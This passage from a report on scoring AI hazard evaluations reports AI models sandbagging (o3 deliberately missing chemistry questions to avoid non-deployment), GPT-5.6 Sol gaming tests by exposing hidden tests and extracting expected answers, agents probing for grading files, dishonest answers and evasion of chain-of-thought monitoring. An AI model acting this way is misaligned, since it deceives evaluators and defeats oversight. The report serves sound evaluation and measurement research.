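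Looking up a solution is harder to classify, because attackers can use the web too. CAISI accepts that full internet access may be the most realistic condition for some tasks. But a competition challenge with a published walkthrough is a poor model of an attack on a company's private network, because no one has posted a solution for attacking that network. Attack code for a known flaw in widely used software may well be public, and a pass that relies on it can count in the same way as one based on recall, if the code is hard enough to find.

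When an agent passes a task by taking a forbidden shortcut, it seems best to count the run as a failure on the intended skill and to record separately what the agent did. If the shortcut required a dangerous skill, the evaluator can design a contained test for that skill. She also needs to run the original task again with the loophole closed, because the first run doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task within the rules.

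## Wrong answers from models that have the capability

A failed run can mislead an evaluator too. Suppose a model correctly explains the band in the PCR control, but the scorer still records a failure. The software may have misread the model's answer letter, the answer key may be wrong, or a safety filter may have cut off the reply. The model may also have run out of tokens before answering, drawn the wrong conclusion from a good explanation, or picked a wrong option on purpose.

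Meta and Reflection each concluded from tests that its model added little or nothing to the risk already posed by other open models, and published the weights. A developer can't recall weights once people have copies, so wrong answers with sound reasoning deserve a close look.

### Misread and unfinished answers

Reflection found a parsing error when it tested its model, Beam, alongside 12 others. Models had to end their answers with the letters of their chosen options, and the evaluation software's instructions marked the place for the letters with a word that began with a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign into their answers, and the software then treated clear selections as missing. Reflection removed the sign from every model's answers before scoring.

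Meta had a similar problem with Code World Model and Llama 4 Maverick, which occasionally wrote multiple-choice answers in the wrong format. It used a language model to extract the final answers before scoring them. This handles more kinds of mistakes than deleting a symbol, but if a reply is unclear, the extracting model might return an option that the tested model never chose. An evaluator can reduce this risk by withholding the answer key from the extracting model and checking a sample by hand.

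Some evaluators count badly formatted answers as failures. In *BioSecBench-Surveillance*, Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues (2026) gave agents genetic sequencing data from patients, wastewater and other sources and asked them, for example, which pathogens were present. An agent that gave the right answer in the wrong file format failed. That is reasonable when another program has to read the file. In a hazard evaluation, however, the concern is usually that a person will read and use the answer, which they could do despite a missing bracket.

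Unfinished answers are harder to interpret because nobody knows what the model would have written. Reflection gives them no credit. Reflection and Meta both allowed up to 65,536 tokens, a limit Meta says it chose to avoid underestimating the models' reasoning. A lower limit can hide most of what a model can do, as it did in the AIME tests of LLM judges. The evaluator can check for this by raising the limit and rerunning the unfinished items.

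Evaluators also disagree about how to score agents that run out of time. Bhasin and colleagues set a six-hour limit and counted timeouts as failures. They argue that experts using the right methods finish well within that time, so an agent that times out has probably taken a wrong or inefficient route. Reflection left timeouts out of its scores.

| Treatment of Beam's 30 attempts | Passes | Pass rate |
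|---|---|---|
| Two timeouts count as failures | 23 of 30 | 76.7% |
| Timeouts left out (Reflection's figure) | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Timeouts and one refusal left out | 23 of 27 | 85.2% |

Before each timeout, Beam had repeatedly called its tools with incorrect arguments. That is a weakness in an agent working alone, so the first figure is the fairest for autonomous work. The timeouts provide little evidence on the narrower question of whether Beam can work out how to divide a sequence. Beam also solved each of the ten sequences at least once, so none of its failures shows that it was unable to solve a sequence.

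### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer is marked as incorrect. The best-known test with errors in its key is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected from nearly 1,000 experts. Its biology and chemistry questions resemble those in some hazard tests, although HLE isn't a hazard evaluation and its rules prohibit questions about weapons of mass destruction.

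In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, used one of its agents and a group of human experts to check 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam. It reported that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted around 30% of the audited answers and supported around 50%, and that the remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

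One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key gave oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only about five atoms, so a model that named a naturally occurring gas would have been marked wrong. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, may not behave like a noble gas, and does not appear in published lists of the noble gases on Earth.

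Scale AI then organised its own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%. The rate rose to 25% when a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Much of the gap between 18% and the earlier estimate of about 30% may therefore come from the rule for counting a question as disputed. Disagreement also doesn't prove that the answer key is wrong, so the 30% figure is better read as a high estimate than an established error rate.

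The way HLE's organisers selected questions helps explain why so many answer keys were doubtful. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), they accepted a question for human review only if leading models failed it. A question with a wrong key passes this filter easily, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. If one submission in 20 had a wrong key and the models were marked wrong on all of those, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000, or 27%. Human reviewers then had to catch the wrong keys, but they did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

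The organisers also encouraged contributors to change a question when a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The opposite check, reading the reasoning behind rejected answers, can reveal an error in the answer key. If several models give the same rejected answer and support it with good reasoning, an expert should recheck the key.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, used a simpler version of this check. Before scoring 73 multiple-choice questions, the researchers reviewed every question that at most one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong answer keys, both in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. One key listed the right three sampling methods in the wrong order. Most of the other questions they reviewed were simply hard or depended on an image.

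This check is biased because it covers only questions that nearly all models failed. Correcting those answer keys can raise scores but rarely lowers them, and the check misses wrong keys that several models match. An evaluator who wants an unbiased estimate should also check a random sample of the questions that models passed.

*HLE-Verified* (2026) reviewed the whole exam, confirming 668 questions as correct and repairing another 1,143. On the questions whose wording or answer key had been wrong, the models' average accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points after the repairs. Two experts repaired each question independently and an expert made the final decision, but models helped check the repairs for consistency, so some of the gain could come from repairs that moved questions towards the answers models tend to give. Clearer wording may also have helped. Even so, a rise that large suggests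 that many of the original failures were due more to faulty questions than to the models.

A model that passes a question with a wrong answer key may be recalling the key. A model that works out the answer properly should get a different answer, and a model is unlikely to match the key by luck on the 76% of HLE questions that require an exact answer. So a model that answers "oganesson" may have seen the question and its key in training.

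A model that matches a wrong key may also have made the same mistake as the person who wrote it. Another HLE question asks how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The keyed answer is one hour. FutureHouse read the relevant US standard as allowing that hour for vials only, and noticed that AI search tools often reached the same wrong answer from a misleading set of slides. A single match therefore proves little. The evidence would be stronger if a model matched many wrong keys and comparable models from before the exam's publication did not.

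Wrong answer keys also limit the score a capable model should get. If 18% of the keys in a subject are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 82%. A score well above that would be a reason to suspect contamination.

### Refusals

Evaluators differ on whether to count refused tasks, which produce no answer to grade. In *BioSecBench-Function* (2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues show how much this can matter. They gave agents experimental data on viruses, bacteria and toxins and asked what the data showed about biological function, such as whether a variant resists a drug. They tested 22 combinations of model and agent software, with three attempts at each of 111 tasks. The table shows four of these combinations.

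| Model and agent software | Pass rate, refusals excluded | Pass rate, refusals as failures | Attempts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 50% | 42% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, PI | 45% | 31% | 31% |
| Grok 4.6, Grok Build | 44% | 44% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, PI | 38% | 25% | 35% |

With refusals excluded, Opus 5 has the highest score of all 22 combinations, at 50.3%. When refusals count as failures, it drops to 42.3% and Grok 4.6 leads with 44.1%.

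The lower figure for Opus 5 measures how often users get a correct answer with the model's safeguards in place. It provides little information about what the model could do without them. Wang, Xu and colleagues prefer the higher figure as a measure of capability because a task can reveal a model's capability only if the model attempts it, and because refusing is sometimes the right response to research that could be misused.

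But the higher figure covers a different set of tasks for each model. On tasks about how easily a pathogen spreads, Opus 4.8 scored 100% with one agent program and 58% with another when refusals were excluded. Runs with the first program ended in refusals on tasks that the model attempted and failed with the second. Counting refusals as failures almost eliminated the apparent difference in skill, with scores of 38% and 36%.

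Bhasin and colleagues point out that a model could raise its score by refusing the tasks it would probably fail. If a model can pass 40 of 100 tasks and refuses 30 of the other 60, its pass rate excluding refusals rises from 40% to 57%. They saw no sign that any model they tested did this.

A refusal is also weaker evidence about the model if the model didn't make the decision. In the BioSecBench-Function runs, the provider's systems blocked the request or the response in every Anthropic refusal and nearly every OpenAI and Google refusal. Only the nine Grok refusals all came from the model itself. A block shows that the filter works on that request, but not whether the model could have done the task, and someone who stole the weights would not face the filter. To measure the capability, the developer has to run the blocked tasks again with the filter off, which an outside evaluator usually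 can't do.

Some refusals look like wrong answers. Meta noticed that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice on how to solve a hacking challenge in Cybench but didn't carry it out. Meta calls these "soft refusals" and thinks they may have contributed to the model's score of zero on the hardest challenges. The three other models each scored 12.5% on those, or one challenge out of eight, so the zero could easily be due to chance.

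Whether a vague reply counts as a refusal or a wrong answer depends on how the test defines a refusal. In its test of advanced biology questions, Reflection counts only an explicit statement of unwillingness as a refusal, so a vague reply would be marked wrong. In its separate test of whether models decline dangerous requests, it does count a reply that offers only general background as a refusal. On three of its multiple-choice tests, including the virology test, Reflection doesn't separate refusals from wrong answers.

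A refusal is less reassuring when a model's weights are published, because users can retrain the model to stop refusing. Meta acknowledges that a fuller assessment of hacking skills would include such retraining, but left it out because it assumed that a typical malicious user is not an expert in developing language models.

### Good analysis with the wrong conclusion

One BioSecBench-Function task shows why evaluators should be careful about giving a model credit when its reasoning contains the key insight but its answer is wrong. The agent had to decide whether a variant of the COVID-19 virus escapes a candidate antibody so strongly that researchers should reject the antibody. Three measurements of binding at a single site showed weak attachment, but a fourth, in which the antibody could attach at several sites at once, showed strong attachment.

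According to Wang, Xu and colleagues, these results can't show whether the variant really escapes or the two kinds of test just behave differently. The right decision is to wait for another experiment. Opus 5 often named the missing experiment in its reasoning but rejected the antibody anyway, failing all eight graded attempts. Every version of Gemini and Grok also failed. When researchers ran the follow-up experiment, the results led them to approve the antibody.

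Opus 5's full reasoning evidently contained something useful, and an expert who read it could have run the experiment. But the task was to decide under conflicting evidence, and the model decided wrongly every time. A novice who relied on that decision would have thrown away a good antibody. Opus 5 appears able to identify the gap in the evidence but did not act on it, so the run should still count as a failure on this task. If the evaluator also wants to know whether the model can suggest the next experiment, she should ask that as a separate question.

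Only GPT-5.6 Luna consistently waited, and it was right in five of six attempts. It had the lowest overall scores, so it may just tend to be cautious. The evaluator could test this by changing the data so that all four measurements show weak binding. A model that understands the problem should then reject the antibody, while one that is merely cautious would still wait.

This is also a task on which nearly every model disagreed with the key, so by the rule in *Beyond Accuracy* someone should review the key. The antibody's later approval gives the key some support, although a decision to wait could have been right even if the experiment had gone the other way. The argument that the two kinds of measurement are not comparable supports the key better, and an expert can check it without knowing the outcome.

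Agents had the same trouble in Bhasin and colleagues' benchmark. On tasks that asked them to flag anything unexpected in a sample, they often ran the correct analysis and found traces of a dangerous organism, but dismissed them as background. They passed only 20% of these tasks.

Hacking tasks require a chain of steps, so partial success can be just as misleading. Meta had four models attack ten practice machines, and whenever a model failed a step, it received the correct result and could try the next one. The models completed between 41% and 54% of the steps on average but never took over a machine. If an attack has six steps and a model has a 50% chance of completing each step, it completes all six less than 2% of the time. The steps a model completes still matter to a skilled attacker who could do the others, so they are worth reporting separately from the pass rate.

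### Deliberate wrong answers

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a paper with a clear example. OpenAI's o3 was given chemistry questions and access to a document stating that models with high scores would not be deployed. In its reasoning, o3 concluded that it should keep its score down and decided to get some questions wrong.

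From the score alone, o3's wrong answers would look like gaps in its knowledge of chemistry, but the reasoning text shows that o3 gave them on purpose. The researchers had given the model a reason to fail, so the example shows that a model can do this, not how often models do it in ordinary hazard evaluations.

A model may intend to underperform without saying so in its reasoning text, so the absence of a stated intention is weak evidence that it tried its best. The evaluator can also remove the document, ask the same questions again and compare the scores. The model might get 90% right without the document. If each question is independent, a model of that ability would score five or less out of ten only about once in 600 tests, so a score that low with the document present would be strong evidence that the document hurt the model's performance. The comparison would not show whether the model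 failed on purpose or the document confused it.

Meta's report on Code World Model gives related evidence from MASK, an honesty test with 1,000 scenarios that pressure a model to contradict its own knowledge. The results show how often reasoning text exposes an answer that conflicts with that knowledge, though they don't measure sandbagging. Where Meta could establish the model's knowledge, 44.8% of its final answers counted as honest. The figure rose to 55.5% when the judge could also read the reasoning, because the reasoning often included the model's actual knowledge or its doubts. The reasoning therefore exposed only about a fifth of the dishonest answers.

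Meta couldn't tell whether the model had disregarded correct information it had without mentioning it, or had failed to detect that its instructions conflicted with the facts. An evaluator who suspects sandbagging faces the same uncertainty. The conclusion in the model's reasoning matched its final answer in about 98% of cases, so comparing the two would rarely have revealed a problem.

A model that sandbags has to suspect that it is being tested, and some models do think about this. When Reflection read the transcripts of its DNA fragment test, it found that several models had speculated about how the grader worked, and that Beam and another model, Inkling 1T, had searched the test environment for grading files but found nothing useful. Inkling 1T passed every completed attempt, as did GLM-5.2, which hardly mentioned grading. Reasoning about the grader is therefore poor evidence of sandbagging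 by itself. It would be more suspicious if a model did much worse on dangerous questions than on harmless ones that experts consider equally difficult, and no filter, refusal or faulty answer key explained the difference.

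## Turning doubtful passes into a reported figure

Reviewers can find the runs that broke the rules and the answers the software misread, but someone has to decide how to count them. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, that decision changed the result by a factor of more than 20. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

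### Three results for one model

METR reports a 50% time horizon, a measure it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. It is not how long the model can work on its own. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on most of the tasks, runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. For a task that takes people t hours, the curve gives the chance of success as

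P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, because P is one half when t equals h.

| Runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the first figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview. The last figure gives Sol an even chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

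Each treatment depends on an assumption about how the model would have done if it had kept to the rules. Counting the runs as failures assumes it would have failed every time. That is probably too harsh, since some models in Kouremetis and colleagues' hacking tests solved many more challenges honestly once a rule forbade cheating. Even so, 11.3 hours isn't a strict lower bound, because any cheating METR missed still counts as success.

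Counting the runs as successes is justified only if the model could have solved those tasks honestly or if the exploits are part of the ability being measured. The second condition would hold in a test of escaping from a controlled environment, but METR wanted to measure ability at software and research work.

Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on its honest runs at tasks of the same length. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining honest runs make it look too good. And if it cheats in all six runs of a task, that task drops out. This left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The choice of tasks affects the estimates even without cheating. When METR (2026) revised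 its suite in January, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

An invented example shows why the horizon is so sensitive to how cheating is scored. Suppose a model passes 80% of four-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks when cheating counts as failure. The curve through those two points crosses 50% at about 12 hours. If counting cheating as success raises the rates to 85% and 75%, the curve is much flatter and doesn't fall to 50% until about 175 hours, almost 11 times the length of the longer tasks. Nobody has observed the model on a task that long, so the figure depends entirely on the shape of the curve.

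The shape of the curve is also open to question. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rises steadily after that. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends reading horizons together with plots that show how well human time predicts difficulty for AI.

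METR judged the risk using other evidence. Benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities suggested that Sol was not far beyond existing models. METR concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. One published comparison fits this view. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that Sol scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and its predecessor GPT-5.5 scored 88.0. But with both scores close to 90, the test has little room to show a large difference. The trend is also fairly weak evidence, because relying on it assumes that Sol is not an exception.

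In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one new task, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the evaluations and found none useful. A model can't pass such a task by extracting hidden tests, but its score depends on expert judgement, which has its own problems.

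### Correcting for an imperfect judge

METR knew which runs were doubtful. An evaluator who has an LLM judge check the reasoning behind each pass doesn't know which of the judge's verdicts are wrong, but she can correct the total if she knows how often the judge errs. The judge approves most of the sound passes and some of the unsound ones, so

approval rate = sound share × approval of sound passes + (1 − sound share) × approval of unsound passes.

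Solving for the sound share gives

sound share = (approval rate − approval of unsound passes) / (approval of sound passes − approval of unsound passes).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

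Suppose a model attempts 200 tasks and passes 120, and the judge approves the reasoning in 90 of those passes, or 75%. From earlier tests, the evaluator knows that the judge approves 95% of sound passes and 60% of unsound ones. The share of passes that are sound is (0.75 − 0.60)/(0.95 − 0.60), or about 43%. That is about 51 passes, which lowers the pass rate from 60% to about 26%. Counting only the 90 passes that the judge approved would have given 45%.

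Uncorrected approval rates tend to overstate the share of sound passes when that share is low and understate it when it is high. For this judge, the crossover is at 92% (0.60/0.65), so its approval rate will nearly always be too high.

The corrected figure is very uncertain. With only 120 passes, sampling error means the approval rate could be from about 67% to 83%. The formula divides this uncertainty by 0.35, the difference between the judge's two approval rates, which almost triples it. The sound share could therefore be from 21% to 65%, and the corrected pass rate from 12% to 39%.

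That range treats the judge's two approval rates as exact, but they come from a sample too. Suppose experts graded 120 other passes by the same model, and the judge approved 57 of the 60 sound ones and 36 of the 60 unsound ones. Lee and colleagues' formula for the interval includes this uncertainty and widens the range to about 6% to 44%. They also suggest having experts grade ten passes of each kind first, then more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. Here that would be the unsound passes, which account for nearly nine tenths of the uncertainty from the judge.

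Experts who can grade 120 other passes could have graded the 120 passes in the test instead. If they found 51 of them sound, the range would be about 20% to 32%, with no need for a judge. Even if the judge read an unlimited number of passes, the uncertainty in its approval rates would leave the sound share uncertain by about 22 percentage points either way. Experts who graded 120 passes at random without the judge would get within about nine points. If the judge approved only 10% of unsound passes, the 22-point uncertainty would fall to about six points, and the judge would be worth using on a large test.

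Another method estimates the share of sound passes from the experts' grades, then uses the judge to adjust that estimate. Suppose experts grade 40 of the 120 passes, chosen at random, and find 16 (40%) sound. The judge approves 70% of those 40 and 77.5% of the other 80, which suggests that the experts' sample was slightly worse than the rest. The evaluator therefore adds part of the 7.5-point difference to the experts' figure. With a weight of 0.4, the estimate becomes 40% + 0.4 × 7.5 percentage points, or 43%. The usual version, PPI++, chooses the weight that minimises the estimate's uncertainty. If the judge can't distinguish sound passes from unsound ones, the weight falls to about zero and the estimate stays close to the experts' figure.

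### When the correction fails

The Rogan–Gladen formula has no such safeguard. If a judge approves 75% of sound passes and 75% of unsound ones, it will approve 75% of any mixture, so the formula divides zero by zero. If a model's real errors are as hard to detect as the ones Taşaltı and colleagues planted, no formula can recover the share of sound passes from the verdicts of judges like theirs.

Nearly equal rates are almost as bad. If the judge approves 76% of sound passes and 74% of unsound ones, an overall approval rate of 75% implies that half the passes are sound, but a rate of 77% implies that 150% of them are, which is impossible.

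When the formula gives a negative share, evaluators usually report zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when comparing scientific reviews, where GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of items were similar. In a hazard evaluation, such a zero would not be good evidence that the model lacks the capability. It would mean that the judge approved fewer passes than the evaluator would expect if all of them were unsound, probably because of chance or wrong error rates.

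The correction also fails when a judge looks for defects and reports none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored transaction agents and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. It flagged nothing in one batch, so the correction had nothing to scale up. When such a judge reports a defect rate of 10%, the study estimates the true rate at 29% to 56%, but only as a rough illustration.

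A judge's error rates can also change from one model to the next. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the graded examples contain a different mixture of right and wrong answers, as long as the error rates stay the same. This suggests that an evaluator could measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* by comparing two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher.

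| Judge | Gemma's lead by raw verdicts | Corrected with shared error rates | PPI++, with separate expert grades for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

Both judges were much better at assessing Qwen's answers than Gemma's. When the correction used the same error rates for both models, it made an already wrong comparison worse, and its 95% intervals excluded the true value for both judges. PPI++ identified the better model but overstated its lead. On mathematics questions, where the judges were better and more consistent, PPI++ gave nearly the right answer.

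This risk applies to hazard evaluations because developers often compare a new model with an older one. If the new model writes more fluently, a judge may approve more of its unsound passes, and a correction based on error rates measured on the older model would then overstate the new model's capability. An evaluator also cannot apply the same discount for cheating to every model. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that the probability of cheating on CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety, ranges from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok.

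When the error rates are doubtful, bounds may be more useful than a single corrected figure. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of their assignment, presents two main figures. The lower one counts only violations that a mechanical check can verify, and the higher one adds those that an LLM judge finds in the remaining runs. If the mechanical check finds violations in 10% of runs and the judge flags 20% of the rest, the figures are 10% and 28%. The judge flags too many runs, so the researchers also report a version corrected for its errors, but only to check how much the result depends on those errors.

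### Ruling a capability out and establishing it

If an evaluator discounts a doubtful pass and the model does have the capability, the developer may release the model with weak safeguards. Accepting the pass when the model lacks the capability may instead lead the developer to restrict it unnecessarily.

Suppose a missed capability would do M units of harm, a needless restriction would do R units, and the probability that the model has the capability is p. Restricting the model is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)R, or equivalently when p is greater than R/(R + M). If a miss does nine times as much harm as a needless restriction, the developer should restrict the model once p exceeds 10%. Missing a capability can also be harder to undo than restricting a model needlessly, especially if the developer has published the weights.

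This argument supports caution in the decision, but it doesn't justify counting every pass. If doubtful passes push every model over a threshold, crossing it no longer helps a regulator identify the models that need the strongest safeguards. The people who set M and R will also disagree about their values. It seems better for the evaluator to publish a range that reflects the uncertainty, and let the developer or regulator apply caution openly, than to build caution into the score.

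Which end of the range matters depends on the claim. An evaluator can rule a capability out only if the most generous reasonable figure falls below the threshold, and can establish it only if the strictest one falls above. In the example with 200 tasks, suppose experts also read the 80 failures and find 12 refusals and four correct answers that were marked wrong because of errors in the answer key.

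| What counts as a pass | Share of 200 tasks |
|---|---|
| Passes with sound reasoning, corrected for judge error | 26% (range 6% to 44%) |
| Passes that the judge approved | 45% |
| All accepted answers | 60% |
| All accepted answers, the refusals and the four correct answers | 68% |

Suppose the threshold is 40%. Including the uncertainty about the judge raises the upper end of the range from 39% to 44%, so an evaluator can't rule the capability out even with the strict estimate of 26%. An evaluator who left out that uncertainty might conclude that the model is safe, because the whole range would be below the threshold.

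The strict figure is also the wrong one for ruling the capability out, because a model can have the capability and still justify its answer badly, as the tests of faithfulness showed. The relevant figure is therefore 68% for ruling the capability out and 6%, the lower end of the strict range, for establishing it. With a threshold of 40%, this test does neither. The evaluator could have experts grade all 120 passes and rerun the doubtful ones with changed questions.

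The generous figure can still be low enough to be useful. On open-ended ProtocolQA, Astra stayed well below the expert line even when OpenAI counted every refusal as a pass. That result doesn't depend on how anyone treats the refusals or the reasoning, although a wrong answer key or deliberate underperformance could make the score too low.

Evaluators also don't need a precise figure to rule out a capability. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR put the 50% time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes, with a best estimate of 162 minutes. The upper figure is almost five times the lower, but METR still judged the model a low-risk improvement, partly because nothing else important to the risk had changed. For Sol, the range under one of the treatments extended to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, so the time horizon alone could not rule anything out.

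Establishing a capability is hardest when sound passes are rare, because a judge's mistaken approvals can then outnumber them. If only two of 120 passes are sound, a judge that approves 95% of sound passes and 5% of unsound ones will approve about eight, and about six of those will be unsound. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a more extreme case from content moderation. When one item in 1,000 breaks the rules, a labeller that wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000 will be wrong in about half its flags. For a rare but dangerous skill, an expert therefore needs to read every approved pass, which is practical when there are only eight.

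### What a report should state

Fiedler's checklist for LLM-judged results asks researchers to state whether they corrected the judge's verdicts, how they measured its error rates, and which sources of uncertainty the intervals include. For a hazard evaluation, the report also has to cover passes that broke the rules and wrong answers that may hide the capability. The invented test could report the following:

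| Item | Entry for the invented test |
|---|---|
| Raw rate | 120 of 200 tasks passed, with one attempt each |
| Range under each treatment | 26% with sound reasoning (6% to 44%, including uncertainty about the judge); 60% for all accepted answers; 68% with refusals and wrong keys |
| Review coverage | The judge read all 120 passes; experts read all 80 failures but none of the passes |
| Judge error rates | Approved 57 of 60 sound passes and 36 of 60 unsound ones, all by the same model |
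| Access to reasoning | Full chain of thought for every attempt |

The third row shows the main weakness of this test, which is that the experts read none of the 120 passes the score is based on. They spent their time on the failures and on the passes used to measure the judge. A reader could not detect this weakness from the percentages.

If the model cheated in some runs, the report should also give the result with those runs counted as failures, with them discarded, and with them counted as successes, as METR did for Sol. A large difference between these results is a reason to close the loopholes and repeat the test. METR notes that the wording of the prompt and the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the report should include that wording.

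A yes or no isn't enough for the last row. For Sol, METR had the raw chain of thought. It also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post, and that it had not changed any conclusions at their request. Readers can't check such a statement, but they can take into account that OpenAI could block conclusions based on non-public information. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

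Full access to the reasoning also doesn't guarantee that it reflects what the model did. In the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the model evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra did in some tests. A report that relies on stated reasoning to accept or reject passes should include the results of any such tests on the same model.
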